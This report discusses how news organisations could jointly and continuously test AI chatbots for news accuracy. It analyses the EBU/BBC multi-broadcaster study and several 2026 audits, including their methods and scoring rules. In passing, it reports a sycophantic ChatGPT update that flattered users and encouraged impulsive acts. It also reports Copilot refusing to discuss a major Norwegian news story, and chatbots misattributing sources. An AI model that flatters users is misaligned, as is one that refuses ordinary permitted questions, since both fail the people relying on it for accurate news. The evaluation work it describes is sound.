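# Lessons from news agencies and fact-checker networks for shared, continuous testing of AI chatbots

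## News pools, fact-checker networks and the testing of chatbots in use

News organisations share a lot of work that none could easily afford alone. Newspapers get reports of distant events from the same agency, public service broadcasters work together through associations such as the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), and fact-checkers in many countries sign up to a shared code and let outsiders check that they follow it.

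People now also get news from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which make mistakes. Finding out how many, and of what kind, takes a lot of labour, because testers have to write questions, put them to each chatbot in each language, and find people who know the subject well enough to mark the answers. They have to do this again whenever the companies change the chatbots. Few newsrooms or university groups could keep that up for long. The institutions that pool reporting and certify fact-checkers may offer a pattern for testing chatbots jointly and continuously, which means repeating comparable tests on a schedule so that changes show.

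### Wire agencies, cooperatives and certified fact-checkers

A wire agency gathers news once and supplies it to many outlets. A correspondent in a distant capital costs about the same whether one paper prints the report or five hundred do, so the cost to each paper falls as more join. *AP says it will offer buyouts* (Bauder, 2026) traces the Associated Press to mid-19th-century New York newspapers that wanted to share the cost of reporting beyond their own territory. Much of the cost of testing a chatbot can be shared in the same way, because a good question and a carefully checked reference answer cost no more to write for fifty users than for one. But the cost of marking grows with every language, since an answer in Finnish needs a marker who reads Finnish.

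The second problem with sharing a supplier is control. An outlet that depends on one agency for its foreign news has reason to worry about who owns that agency, since the owner could raise the price or favour a rival. A cooperative deals with this by having the members who rely on the service own and govern it. But a cooperative cannot by itself stop free riding, the use of a shared result by people who pay nothing towards it. An agency can at least cut off a paper that stops paying, but anyone can use a chatbot test result once it is published.

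Fact-checker networks solve a different problem, which is how outsiders can know which fact-checkers to trust. A reader, or a company that wants to hire fact-checkers in forty countries, cannot look into the methods and funding of every outlet. So a network publishes a code, outside assessors check each applicant against it, and an outlet that passes becomes certified. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), at the Poynter Institute in the United States, runs the most widely used scheme. The assessors look at how an outlet works, so their approval is a reason to take its verdicts seriously but does not guarantee that any one verdict is right.

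### How many people get news from chatbots

Across the 48 markets surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 10% of people use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Use doubled to 14% in South Korea and to 12% in Greece, but did not grow in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts use at 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) summarises a separate survey of six countries, in which the share using chatbots for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026.

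The figure is much higher for the United Kingdom, where *News Report 2026* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 21% of adults use AI tools for news. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, adds that the figure comes from 5,397 interviews, that it reaches 37% among people aged 25 to 34, and that 13% of all respondents had used ChatGPT for this purpose. The Reuters Institute counts use in a week, while Ofcom asks about the past month and has since 2025 encouraged people to think of "news" more broadly, including what they come across in passing. Ofcom warns that this new approach raises reported consumption on every platform. It had also never asked about AI before, so there is no earlier figure from which to measure growth.

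People also see AI answers they didn't look for, which neither survey of deliberate chatbot use measures. In Simon's survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine during the previous week, though not necessarily about news. Google turns off its AI summaries for some queries about breaking stories.

In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, against 19% from search. Only 9% use chatbots for news at all, so over four in ten of those users say they click through, though people tend to overstate their good habits in surveys. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable, which means they are using the chatbot as a fact-checker even though no assessor has compared it with any code of standards.

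In October 2025 the EBU and the BBC published a joint study that found significant problems in 45% of the chatbot answers they tested. By July 2026 the EBU was asking for enforceable accountability from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). To enforce this, a regulator would need up-to-date measurements that did not come from the companies.

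### The model and the deployed chatbot

Every chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The public uses the model only as part of a deployed chatbot, which adds hidden instructions that the company places before each conversation (the system prompt), usually a web search, and filters that block or alter some answers. Changing any of these additions may change the answers, even if the model stays the same.

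Hidden instructions can change a chatbot's answers considerably, as happened with Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In 2025 *New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, the interface that lets outside programs send questions to a model. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the reporters recreated earlier versions of the chatbot by attaching the hidden instructions that xAI had used on different dates. Asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the mid-May instructions but named the left under those of 6 July, which called for "politically incorrect" answers.

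The overall shift was less consistent than that example suggests. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that updates up to 11 July had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, with the leftward shifts mostly on social issues such as abortion. But xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Testing only that version would have revealed little about what people on X were reading.

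Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, that new instructions can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update. These instructions can also disappear before anyone studies them. In February 2025, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, users noticed that an instruction had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

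Web search can also cause odd behaviour in chatbots. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that when people asked Grok 4 for its surname in July 2025, it had none, so it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", from a viral meme. xAI responded by rewriting the hidden instructions again. A test with web search turned off would have missed the fault.

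### Why one test before release is not enough

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a long account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to this account, the company moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it proactively.

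Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI rewrote the chatbot's hidden instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

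So within a week, people using GPT-4o got the old version, then the new one, then the new one with different instructions, then the old one again, all under the same name. The same test run on 20 April and 20 May would probably have missed these changes. It would also be hard to reconstruct the episode afterwards as the *New York Times* did with Grok's, because that method requires both the old instructions and access to the old model. Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted the replacement text, complained that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, did not publish its instructions. If a company withholds either the instructions or the model, the only record of how its chatbot answered on a given day is one that someone made that day.

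The case is a limited argument for testing by news organisations. Flattery is not a factual error, so a list of plain questions about current affairs might have missed it, as OpenAI's own evaluations did. To catch it, a news test would have needed questions in which the user states something false and expects agreement.

Smaller shifts seem to happen all the time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a test in which several chatbots scored the same items day after day in the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The researchers also ran each item twice on the same day to measure how much the answers varied by chance. For every model, answers differed more between consecutive days than within a single day, by an extra 0.08 to 0.20 points for the items on presidential actions. After 25 days the gap had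 grown to between 0.46 and 0.62 points for Google's Gemini and for Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus. That was still smaller than the difference between those models and the others on a single day, which was 0.67 to 0.88 points. These results suggest that a month-old test can still be used to distinguish one chatbot from another, but does not reliably predict exactly how either will answer today.

The researchers suggest that the drift may have occurred because the company updated the model or changed how it routes questions, or because the web pages the chatbot searches shifted with public opinion. The cause is harder to identify for news than for most subjects because the correct answers also change. For example, a correct reply about who leads a party becomes wrong when the leader resigns, even if the chatbot stays the same.

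Repetition helps to separate these causes, provided the questions stay the same. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), researchers queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using a fixed survey of more than 12,000 questions, to track both the companies' changes and the effects of outside events. If all the chatbots change their answers on the day a candidate withdraws, the withdrawal is the likely cause. If only one changes its answers, on a day without major news, its maker has probably altered something. This comparison requires asking several chatbots the same questions each time. The researchers acknowledge, however, that a fixed list of questions cannot adapt to events.

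### Outside and inside, separate and pooled

The *New York Times* did not need xAI's permission for its experiment because it ran an outside test, which uses the same product or paid interface that any user can reach. An inside audit relies on information or access that the company has to grant. OpenAI's account of April 2025 includes examples of such information, namely the results of the trial on users, the doubts of the expert testers, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI was reviewing itself, whereas an audit would give the same material to someone else. Without that material, an outside tester could have shown that ChatGPT had become more flattering but could only have guessed why.

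The newspaper also worked alone, choosing its own questions and testing mainly one chatbot. Such tests are quick to organise, but their results can rarely be compared. If a second newspaper puts sixty other questions to Gemini and marks the answers by different rules, readers can't tell from the two articles which chatbot is better. In a pooled test, several organisations share the questions, labour, costs or results under common rules, as the EBU and the BBC did. They have to agree on those rules beforehand, which is slow work among competitors.

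Pooling tests and giving testers access to a company's records are separate choices. A group of broadcasters can test a chatbot together from outside, and a company can open its records to a single auditor. Most of what news organisations know how to do together can be done from outside, without a company's consent.

### What a joint scheme has to settle

Some parts of the news model may well carry over to chatbot testing while others do not.

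- The test needs core questions, which every participant puts to every chatbot, and calibration, the training and checking of graders so that the same answer gets the same mark in Lisbon and in Helsinki.
- Someone has to decide how often to repeat it, given that the April 2025 episode lasted less than a week and that daily marking by people is expensive.
- Outside access may be enough for some purposes. For others the testers will need an inside audit, and perhaps a law that obliges companies to allow one.
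- The members could own the scheme, as in a cooperative, or leave it to a company, a university or a public body.
- The money has to come from somewhere, in spite of free riding, and has to last if a large payer leaves.
- Readers in one country need a reason to trust testers in another, which is the problem that certification solves for fact-checkers.
- Testers need independence from the companies they test, and news organisations are not neutral here. Chatbots compete with them for readers, and some news organisations also sell to the companies that make them: Google, for one, pays the Associated Press to supply news to Gemini.
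- Finally, a shared source spreads its errors as efficiently as its facts. A mistake in a wire report can appear in hundreds of papers within the hour, and a faulty core question would distort the results of every participant at once.

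## How 22 broadcasters tested four chatbots together

The fullest example of a pooled test by newsrooms grew out of a smaller test by the BBC. In December 2024 the BBC put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Its journalists marked 362 of the answers and found significant issues in 51%. The BBC published the results in February 2025. Almost one in five of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) by DW, Germany's international broadcaster. But a single newsroom working in English could not tell whether the chatbots had the same problems in other languages or with other news sites.

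Working with the EBU, the BBC and 21 other public service broadcasters repeated the exercise in 18 countries and 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the method in enough detail that another group could copy most of it. The broadcasters used the free version of each chatbot with its default settings.

### Choosing and asking the questions

The project team made a long list of the questions that BBC audiences searched for most often, and added similar data from the EBU. It then surveyed the participants and kept the 30 questions on which the most newsrooms had published something that a chatbot could use as a source. These core questions included "Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" The team did not consider difficulty when choosing questions, or try to trick the chatbots. Participants could also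 add questions about local and national affairs, and some did.

Eighteen broadcasters translated the core questions, while the BBC, Canada's CBC, DW and the American network NPR asked them in English. Finland's Yle worked in both Finnish and Swedish, so the 22 broadcasters produced 23 sets of answers.

Each question began with a prefix naming the broadcaster, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how chatbots use their journalism. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites. They lifted those blocks for the test and restored them afterwards, so the chatbots had freer access to their reporting than in everyday use.

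Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters entered each question in a new conversation and saved the answer with its links. Thirty questions, four chatbots and 23 sets should have produced 2,760 answers. Refusals, technical failures and absent markers reduced that to 2,709, and the optional questions added another 353.

The team considered including Google's AI summaries, but in trials they often did not appear for current news questions. The study therefore covers only chatbots that people open deliberately.

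### Marking the answers

271 journalists marked the answers, an average of about 11 each. They did not know which chatbot had written which answer, although some may have guessed. Copilot's answers tended to be short, for example, and Perplexity's often came with long lists of links.

The journalists judged each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotations
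- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer kept opinion apart from fact
- editorialisation, where the chatbot adds a judgement that is missing from the source and that readers might blame on the broadcaster
- context, meaning whether a non-expert would learn enough to understand the issue

For each criterion, markers could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". Markers had to judge each answer by the facts on the day it was given, so later developments in a story did not count against the chatbot.

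Before the journalists started marking, the central team sent out written and video briefings, definitions of each criterion, and examples to distinguish "some" issues from "significant" ones. After the marking, each broadcaster's project team reviewed every significant issue its journalists had reported, to see whether the evidence supported it and whether it was in the right category. The central team then went over all the data again. The first check was better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors, because it concentrated on answers that a journalist had already marked down.

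### What the journalists found

The most widely reported figure comes from the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content 45%* (2025), which found that 45% of answers to the core questions had at least one significant issue. Including minor issues brings the share to 81%. The table gives the percentage of each chatbot's answers with a significant issue. The rows on factual accuracy, context and quotations are partly calculated from the counts in the EBU's appendix.

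| Significant issue (%) | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Factual accuracy, leaving out quotations | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Quotations (only answers that had any) | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |

Gemini raises the overall figure considerably; the other three chatbots averaged about 34%. Although Gemini was by far the worst overall, it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors excluding quotations, perhaps partly because many of its answers were short. Including quotations, the error rate was between 18% and 22% for each chatbot and 20% across all answers.

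The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much weight a reader gives to sourcing. The study counted any answer without a direct link to a source as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true. So the 45% counts both a correct answer with no link and Copilot's reply to the Dutch broadcaster NOS/NPO, in which it named Francis as the current Pope and also gave the date of his death. Both faults matter to someone who wants to check what a chatbot says, but a company would have to fix them in different ways.

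The chatbots almost never declined to answer. Across core and optional questions, they refused only 17 times out of 3,113.

### Had the chatbots improved?

The BBC was the only participant with an earlier round to compare, and the share of its answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The 37% is based on 237 answers, including some to the BBC's optional questions. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, almost entirely because Gemini and Copilot improved, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. Failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Gemini's sourcing hardly changed, and 47% of its answers to the BBC still had significant sourcing issues.

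Two changes in method make it hard to say how much of this was real progress. The BBC used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. If the paid versions were better, the comparison understates the improvement. The BBC also ran the first round alone and could choose its questions closer to the test, so that round probably included more developing stories, which chatbots find hard. That would make the second round easier and overstate the improvement. The published figures don't show which effect was larger. The fall is too big to be due to chance, but it reflects changes in the whole exercise, not just in the chatbots.

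### Calibration between newsrooms

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% in one of the 23 sets to 67% in another. The range was 8% to 40% for accuracy issues and 14% to 51% for sourcing issues. With about 120 answers in each set, chance alone would rarely move a newsroom's result more than ten points from the average, so something else must have differed between the sets.

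The EBU lists several possible explanations. Chatbots may handle some languages worse than others, or find fewer good sources in them. Some broadcasters have a stronger presence on the web, or websites that are easier for a chatbot to read. Some journalists may also have marked more strictly than others, despite the briefing material. The EBU accepts that differences in marking probably contributed, and cautions that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

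Language cannot be the whole explanation, because DW and the BBC both asked their questions in English and still got different results. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports significant issues in 53% of DW's answers, against 37% of the BBC's. The two sets are not identical, since the BBC's figure includes local questions and each broadcaster asked for its own sources, but most of the questions were the same and were asked within the same few weeks.

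Journalists would agree on whether Francis was still Pope, but they could differ in how strictly they judged nuances. When asked about Marine Le Pen, ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that her party's leader, Jordan Bardella, lacked "experience", whereas the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". RTVE's journalist considered this "a very relevant nuance". A colleague in another country might have let it pass, and both could defend their decision under the written definition.

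Comparing how often answers contain links avoids the problem, because a computer can search for "http" without any human judgement. Answers in English were significantly more likely to contain at least one link. So language affects at least one thing that users need, but how far it affects accuracy remains unknown.

The broadcasters could have partly separated the two causes, because several of them share a language. ARD, ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF all worked in German. If ARD had marked a sample of ZDF's answers without seeing ZDF's marks, any difference in the marks could only have come from the markers. The four newsrooms working in English could have done the same, and Yle's journalists could have marked answers in both Finnish and Swedish to compare marking across the two languages. The EBU reports no such exchange and gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed.

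A raw agreement rate would also need careful interpretation. Two newsrooms that each flagged 45% of answers at random would still agree about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.5), so agreement on 60% of answers would be only a little better than guessing. Exchanging 20 answers per set would have added 460 markings to the 2,709, a sizeable extra burden but well worth it to know what the range of 26% to 67% means.

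Uneven marking affects the comparison between chatbots less. Every newsroom marked all four, so a few strict newsrooms cannot explain Gemini's poor results. But uneven marking could distort comparisons between rounds of a continuous test. If the newsroom that recorded 67% dropped out before the next round, the average would fall by about a point even if every chatbot gave the same answers. If several strict newsrooms left, the fall could look like progress. To track change over time, a pool therefore has to either keep the same members or report the results of those that took part in both rounds, as the EBU did with the BBC.

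### Effects of the prefix and the question list

The prefix may have caused some of the faults the journalists recorded. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE" but linked to another organisation or gave no link. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of answers. When CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed its explanation to CBC News several times, but none of its five links led to CBC. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to the prefix by mentioning the broadcaster without using its reporting.

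Few ordinary users name a broadcaster when they ask about a news event such as a fire, so Gemini's 72% rate of sourcing problems may be higher than the rate they see. Some of the other chatbots' errors also depended on the prefix asking for a broadcaster's sources. For example, ChatGPT wrongly answered that ZDF had no information about the World Cup, and it probably wouldn't have mentioned ZDF without the prefix.

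The prefix explains at most part of Gemini's poor results, because the other three chatbots received the same instruction and did much better. Also, 42% of Gemini's answers contained no direct link to any source, even though it had been asked for sources. If two or three newsrooms had put the same 30 questions to Gemini again without the prefix, as a control, the difference would have shown how much of the problem came from the wording.

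The choice of questions also affected the results. Because 22 organisations had to agree on the list, and most had to translate it, they fixed it further ahead than the BBC had done alone, which made it less likely to include fast-moving stories. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found a significant issue in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of those about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Any overall error rate for news questions therefore depends on which questions are asked. A list with more breaking news would probably have produced an overall rate above 45%, and a list of settled facts a much lower one.

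Choosing stories that most participants had covered also favoured large international events, many of them involving Donald Trump. Only the optional questions covered local news, where a national broadcaster's knowledge is most useful, and the headline figures exclude those questions.

### What the pool gained and what it paid

No single participant could have marked answers in 14 languages. The broadcasters also contributed local knowledge, not just language skills. Czech Radio's journalists knew that Czech law neither permits nor forbids surrogacy, so they spotted Perplexity's false claim that it was prohibited. They also recognised that ChatGPT and Copilot had both cited a website that Czech military intelligence had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. In Norway, Copilot refused to discuss the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients. The broadcaster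 NRK knew that this was one of the biggest Norwegian news stories of the past year or more, whereas an outsider might have taken the refusal for sensible caution.

The finding was also harder to dismiss because the same faults appeared in so many places. A company could blame poor results in one language on a quirk of one website, but every chatbot made errors in every participating newsroom. The EBU calls the study one of the largest of its kind across different markets, and its members used the results to press European and national regulators to enforce existing law. The results also contributed to a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out". Its principles include payment for the use of journalism, according to Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out*, so the testers had an interest in the outcome.

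The EBU suggests that a chatbot may give different answers in different places, but its example compares two different chatbots. When asked about the main targets of Trump's trade war, ChatGPT named Canada and Mexico in Radio-Canada's test, while Perplexity named the European Union in the test by the Belgian broadcaster VRT. All the participants had put this question to all four chatbots, so the EBU could have made a better comparison by using the same chatbot's answers in both countries.

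The main burden was labour. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, particularly when its sources were missing or irrelevant. It also took time to settle the questions beforehand and to collect and check the marks afterwards. More than four months passed between the last answer on 10 June and publication in late October. By then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT had changed from GPT-4o to a basic version of GPT-5, while Gemini still used 2.5 Flash. The ChatGPT results therefore described a model that new users would no longer get by default, and nobody had tested its replacement in the same way.

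### The Toolkit

The broadcasters published a guide to what can go wrong alongside their results. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) names four components of a good answer: accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sourcing. It then divides the failures into 38 types in seven groups. Sourcing has 14 types, including links to pages that don't exist, inappropriate use of partisan sources, and false statements that a broadcaster has not covered a story. Accuracy has eight, including outdated facts, events in the wrong order and invented causes. The other groups are quotations (four), context (three), opinion (two), editorialisation (one) and "operational" problems (six), which include sycophancy, unjustified refusals and an over-confident tone.

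The Toolkit may stay useful to a joint scheme for longer than the percentages. Questions about Pope Francis go out of date, but a list of error types can be applied to any news story, and newsrooms that join later can use the Toolkit's examples to train their markers. The Toolkit can also make a score more informative, since a company learns more from hearing that most of the errors came from old articles than from hearing only that 20% of answers were inaccurate.

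In the study itself, journalists marked the answers on the five broad criteria and described the faults in their own words. The published results give frequencies for only a few of the 38 types. The types also overlap, since one sentence can be out of date, badly sourced and over-confident at once. Counting them in a later round would require rules on whether to record such a sentence as one fault or three, and markers could also disagree about how to apply those rules.

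### The companies' replies and the missing second round

The companies showed little sign of engaging with the findings in public. *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows*, a Reuters report carried by Deccan Herald, says the agency had asked them for comment and repeats older, general statements. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, while OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working on invented or misleading answers. Perplexity's website claimed 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the broadcasters had tested its ordinary free search. DW had only a statement OpenAI gave the BBC about the first study in February, which said the company helped users discover quality journalism through summaries, quotations and links. None of these statements disputes a particular mark or explains a particular error.

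In its October 2025 press release, the EBU called continued independent monitoring essential and said that it and its members were "seeking options" for continuing the research on a rolling basis. But according to the EBU's report, the method relied too heavily on journalists to be run regularly at the scale a useful benchmark would need.

The rolling version does not appear to have started by early December 2026. The EBU's research calendar for the year lists no second edition, only a report on public service media and AI due in the last quarter, with no indication that it includes new tests. In July 2026, Advanced Television's report on the EBU's appeal for accountability still used the 45% figure from the first edition, which was based on answers that were by then more than a year old.

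## Why separate audits give different numbers

While the broadcasters looked for a way to repeat their test, other groups tested chatbots on the news in 2026. Each group used its own questions and its own definition of a wrong answer. One found that the best chatbots were right more than nine times in ten, while another found problems in nine in ten answers about elections.

The high scores come from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group based mainly at Stanford University. The group put 2,100 questions to six chatbots over 14 days in February. The questions were drawn from same-day articles by six regional services of BBC News, which publish in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and each had five possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude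 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 69.0%.

Chatbots did badly in an audit by Forum AI, a start-up co-founded by Campbell Brown, who used to run news partnerships at Meta. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

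Two smaller tests looked only at false or doubtful claims. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. The chatbots debunked it about three-quarters of the time, which NPR thought was surprisingly good. In Britain, the fact-checking charity Full Fact spent five months asking chatbots about claims its reporters were checking, and in August it published a list of 39 major errors.

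| | Suzgun and colleagues | Forum AI | NPR with NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Programming interface, with web search on | Not specified in the launch post | The products themselves, by hand | Programming interface |
| Source of questions | Same-day BBC articles | Its own prompts on news subjects | 15 false stories tracked by NewsGuard | Claims its reporters were about to write up |
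| Ordinary or adversarial | Ordinary, plus a separate set with false premises | Mostly ordinary, some on contested opinions | Half neutral, half assuming the false story | Neutral wording, but doubtful claims |
| Grader | A program that reads the chosen option | AI judges trained on experts' marks | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks | Full Fact's staff |
| Failure | Wrong option | Factual error, partisan lean or poor source | Anything short of a clear debunk | A "major error" |
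| Headline figure | Best four chatbots over 90% right | 90% of election answers flawed | About three-quarters debunked | 39 errors, no total |

### What counts as a failure

Forum AI's results alone span almost the whole range. About 9% of ChatGPT's answers had a factual error. Across all four chatbots the figure was about 30%, and for election questions alone it was nearly 36%. Counting bias and poor sources as well raises the election figure to 90%. A journalist could therefore correctly report either 9% or 90% from the same set of answers.

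At least 54% of the election answers must therefore have failed without containing a factual error. The launch post does not break down the 90%, so it is hard to tell what was wrong with them. Across all subjects, almost a quarter of answers failed the neutrality check and about 15% cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, so at most 40% had either fault. Either the chatbots did much worse on these two points when asked about elections, or the source check covered more than state media. Over 45% of all answers cited a commercial source such as a retailer or a consulting firm, which Forum AI considers risky but not always a fault.

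Full Fact's 39 has a different problem, which is that it can count several chatbots' wrong answers as one error. Its list has one entry for each claim that at least one chatbot got wrong before Full Fact published its article, and another if the mistakes continued or new ones appeared afterwards. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one version of Gemini all treated a faked photograph of people linking hands around a power plant in Iran as genuine, and this counts as one error. Counting each chatbot's wrong answers separately would give 67. Neither number is an error rate, because Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked.

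### One answer under three rules

An invented example shows how much the rules matter. Suppose a fire damages the ferry terminal in the town of Marholm on a Monday. Investigators blame an electrical fault, but Russian state media claim that a Ukrainian drone hit the building. Someone asks a chatbot what caused the fire, and gets this answer:

> Investigators have concluded that an electrical fault started Tuesday's fire at the Marholm ferry terminal. Reports describe a drone strike, and several witnesses heard a buzzing sound before the explosion, but investigators found no trace of a drone.

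In a multiple-choice test like the one by Suzgun and colleagues, a chatbot that had reached this conclusion would pick "an electrical fault" and be marked correct. The program checks only the chosen option, so the wrong day and the opening about a drone strike would not affect the score.

NPR asked three things about each answer: whether it began with a direct and accurate reply, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sourcing at any point, and whether it ended with the right conclusion. Three yeses counted as a debunk, three noes as a complete fail, and any mixture as "muddled". The Marholm answer gets a no and two yeses, so NPR would class it as muddled and not include it among the three-quarters that succeeded. But when NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all, so the Marholm answer would pass.

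Forum AI would fail the answer because it gives the wrong day for the fire, which was on Monday. If the chatbot had also linked to the Russian outlet, the answer would have two faults but still count as one failure. Putting the investigators' conclusion first would satisfy NPR but not change Forum AI's result, while correcting the day would satisfy Forum AI but not change NPR's. A hundred answers like this one would give a failure rate of 0% in the multiple-choice test and 100% in Forum AI's. NPR could report either figure, depending on which comparison it was making.

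Chatbots often repeat a false claim and then add a caveat. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI added in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation, but NPR did not count this as a debunk. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* is also strict, and counts an answer that repeats a false claim with only a caveat as misinformation. It counts refusals separately, so its results distinguish chatbots that decline to answer from those that repeat false claims.

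Google told NPR that many of the "failed" responses gave people useful context and links, and that may well be true of some of them. The usefulness of a late caveat depends on how far people read, which none of these audits measured.

### Harder subjects

Forum AI's results varied widely by subject, as they did in the broadcasters' test. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, which draws on Forum AI's white paper, 26% of answers to "evergreen" prompts had a factual error, compared with 44% for breaking news. The error rate was 27% for prompts about the economy, prices and tariffs, and 45% for prompts about Iran and war powers.

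Language had a similar effect in the Stanford test. The six chatbots together got 91.3% of the English questions right but only 79.3% of the Hindi ones, while the other four languages were close to English. The chatbots could read Hindi well enough, but they often searched in English and found a different figure. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language site that put it at 10–12%. The test marked this wrong because the BBC article was the standard. Part of the gap may also come from BBC Hindi carrying more local news, and from the researchers' use of servers in the United States, which may have steered the searches towards English pages.

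Other designers make their questions hard on purpose. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which generates questions automatically from recent articles, requires chatbots to make several searches and combine what they find. A low score on such a test is useful to an engineer, but it is a poor guide to how often a chatbot misinforms people who ask simple questions, such as who won yesterday's election.

Full Fact found less serious errors when it changed its questions. In the five-month trial, most errors concerned pictures and videos, many of them made with AI. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, Full Fact's staff marked answers to 22 questions that ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The errors were more mundane, such as out-of-date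 figures, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied to all of it.

### The wording of the question

Suzgun and colleagues also tried questions with a small mistake built in. One asked what percentage of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The 53% figure in the BBC article came from another organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform, so the right choice was a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". On American and Canadian news, GPT-5's error rate was 12% with ordinary questions and 81% with the flawed ones, while Grok 4's rose from 4% to 30%.

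An audit's results also depend on its scoring rule. Claude noticed 78% of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 46% of the time. Grok noticed 59% but gave the right final answer 70% of the time, because its searches often led it to the correct facts anyway. Claude would rank above Grok if the test scored warnings to the user, but well below it if the test scored final answers.

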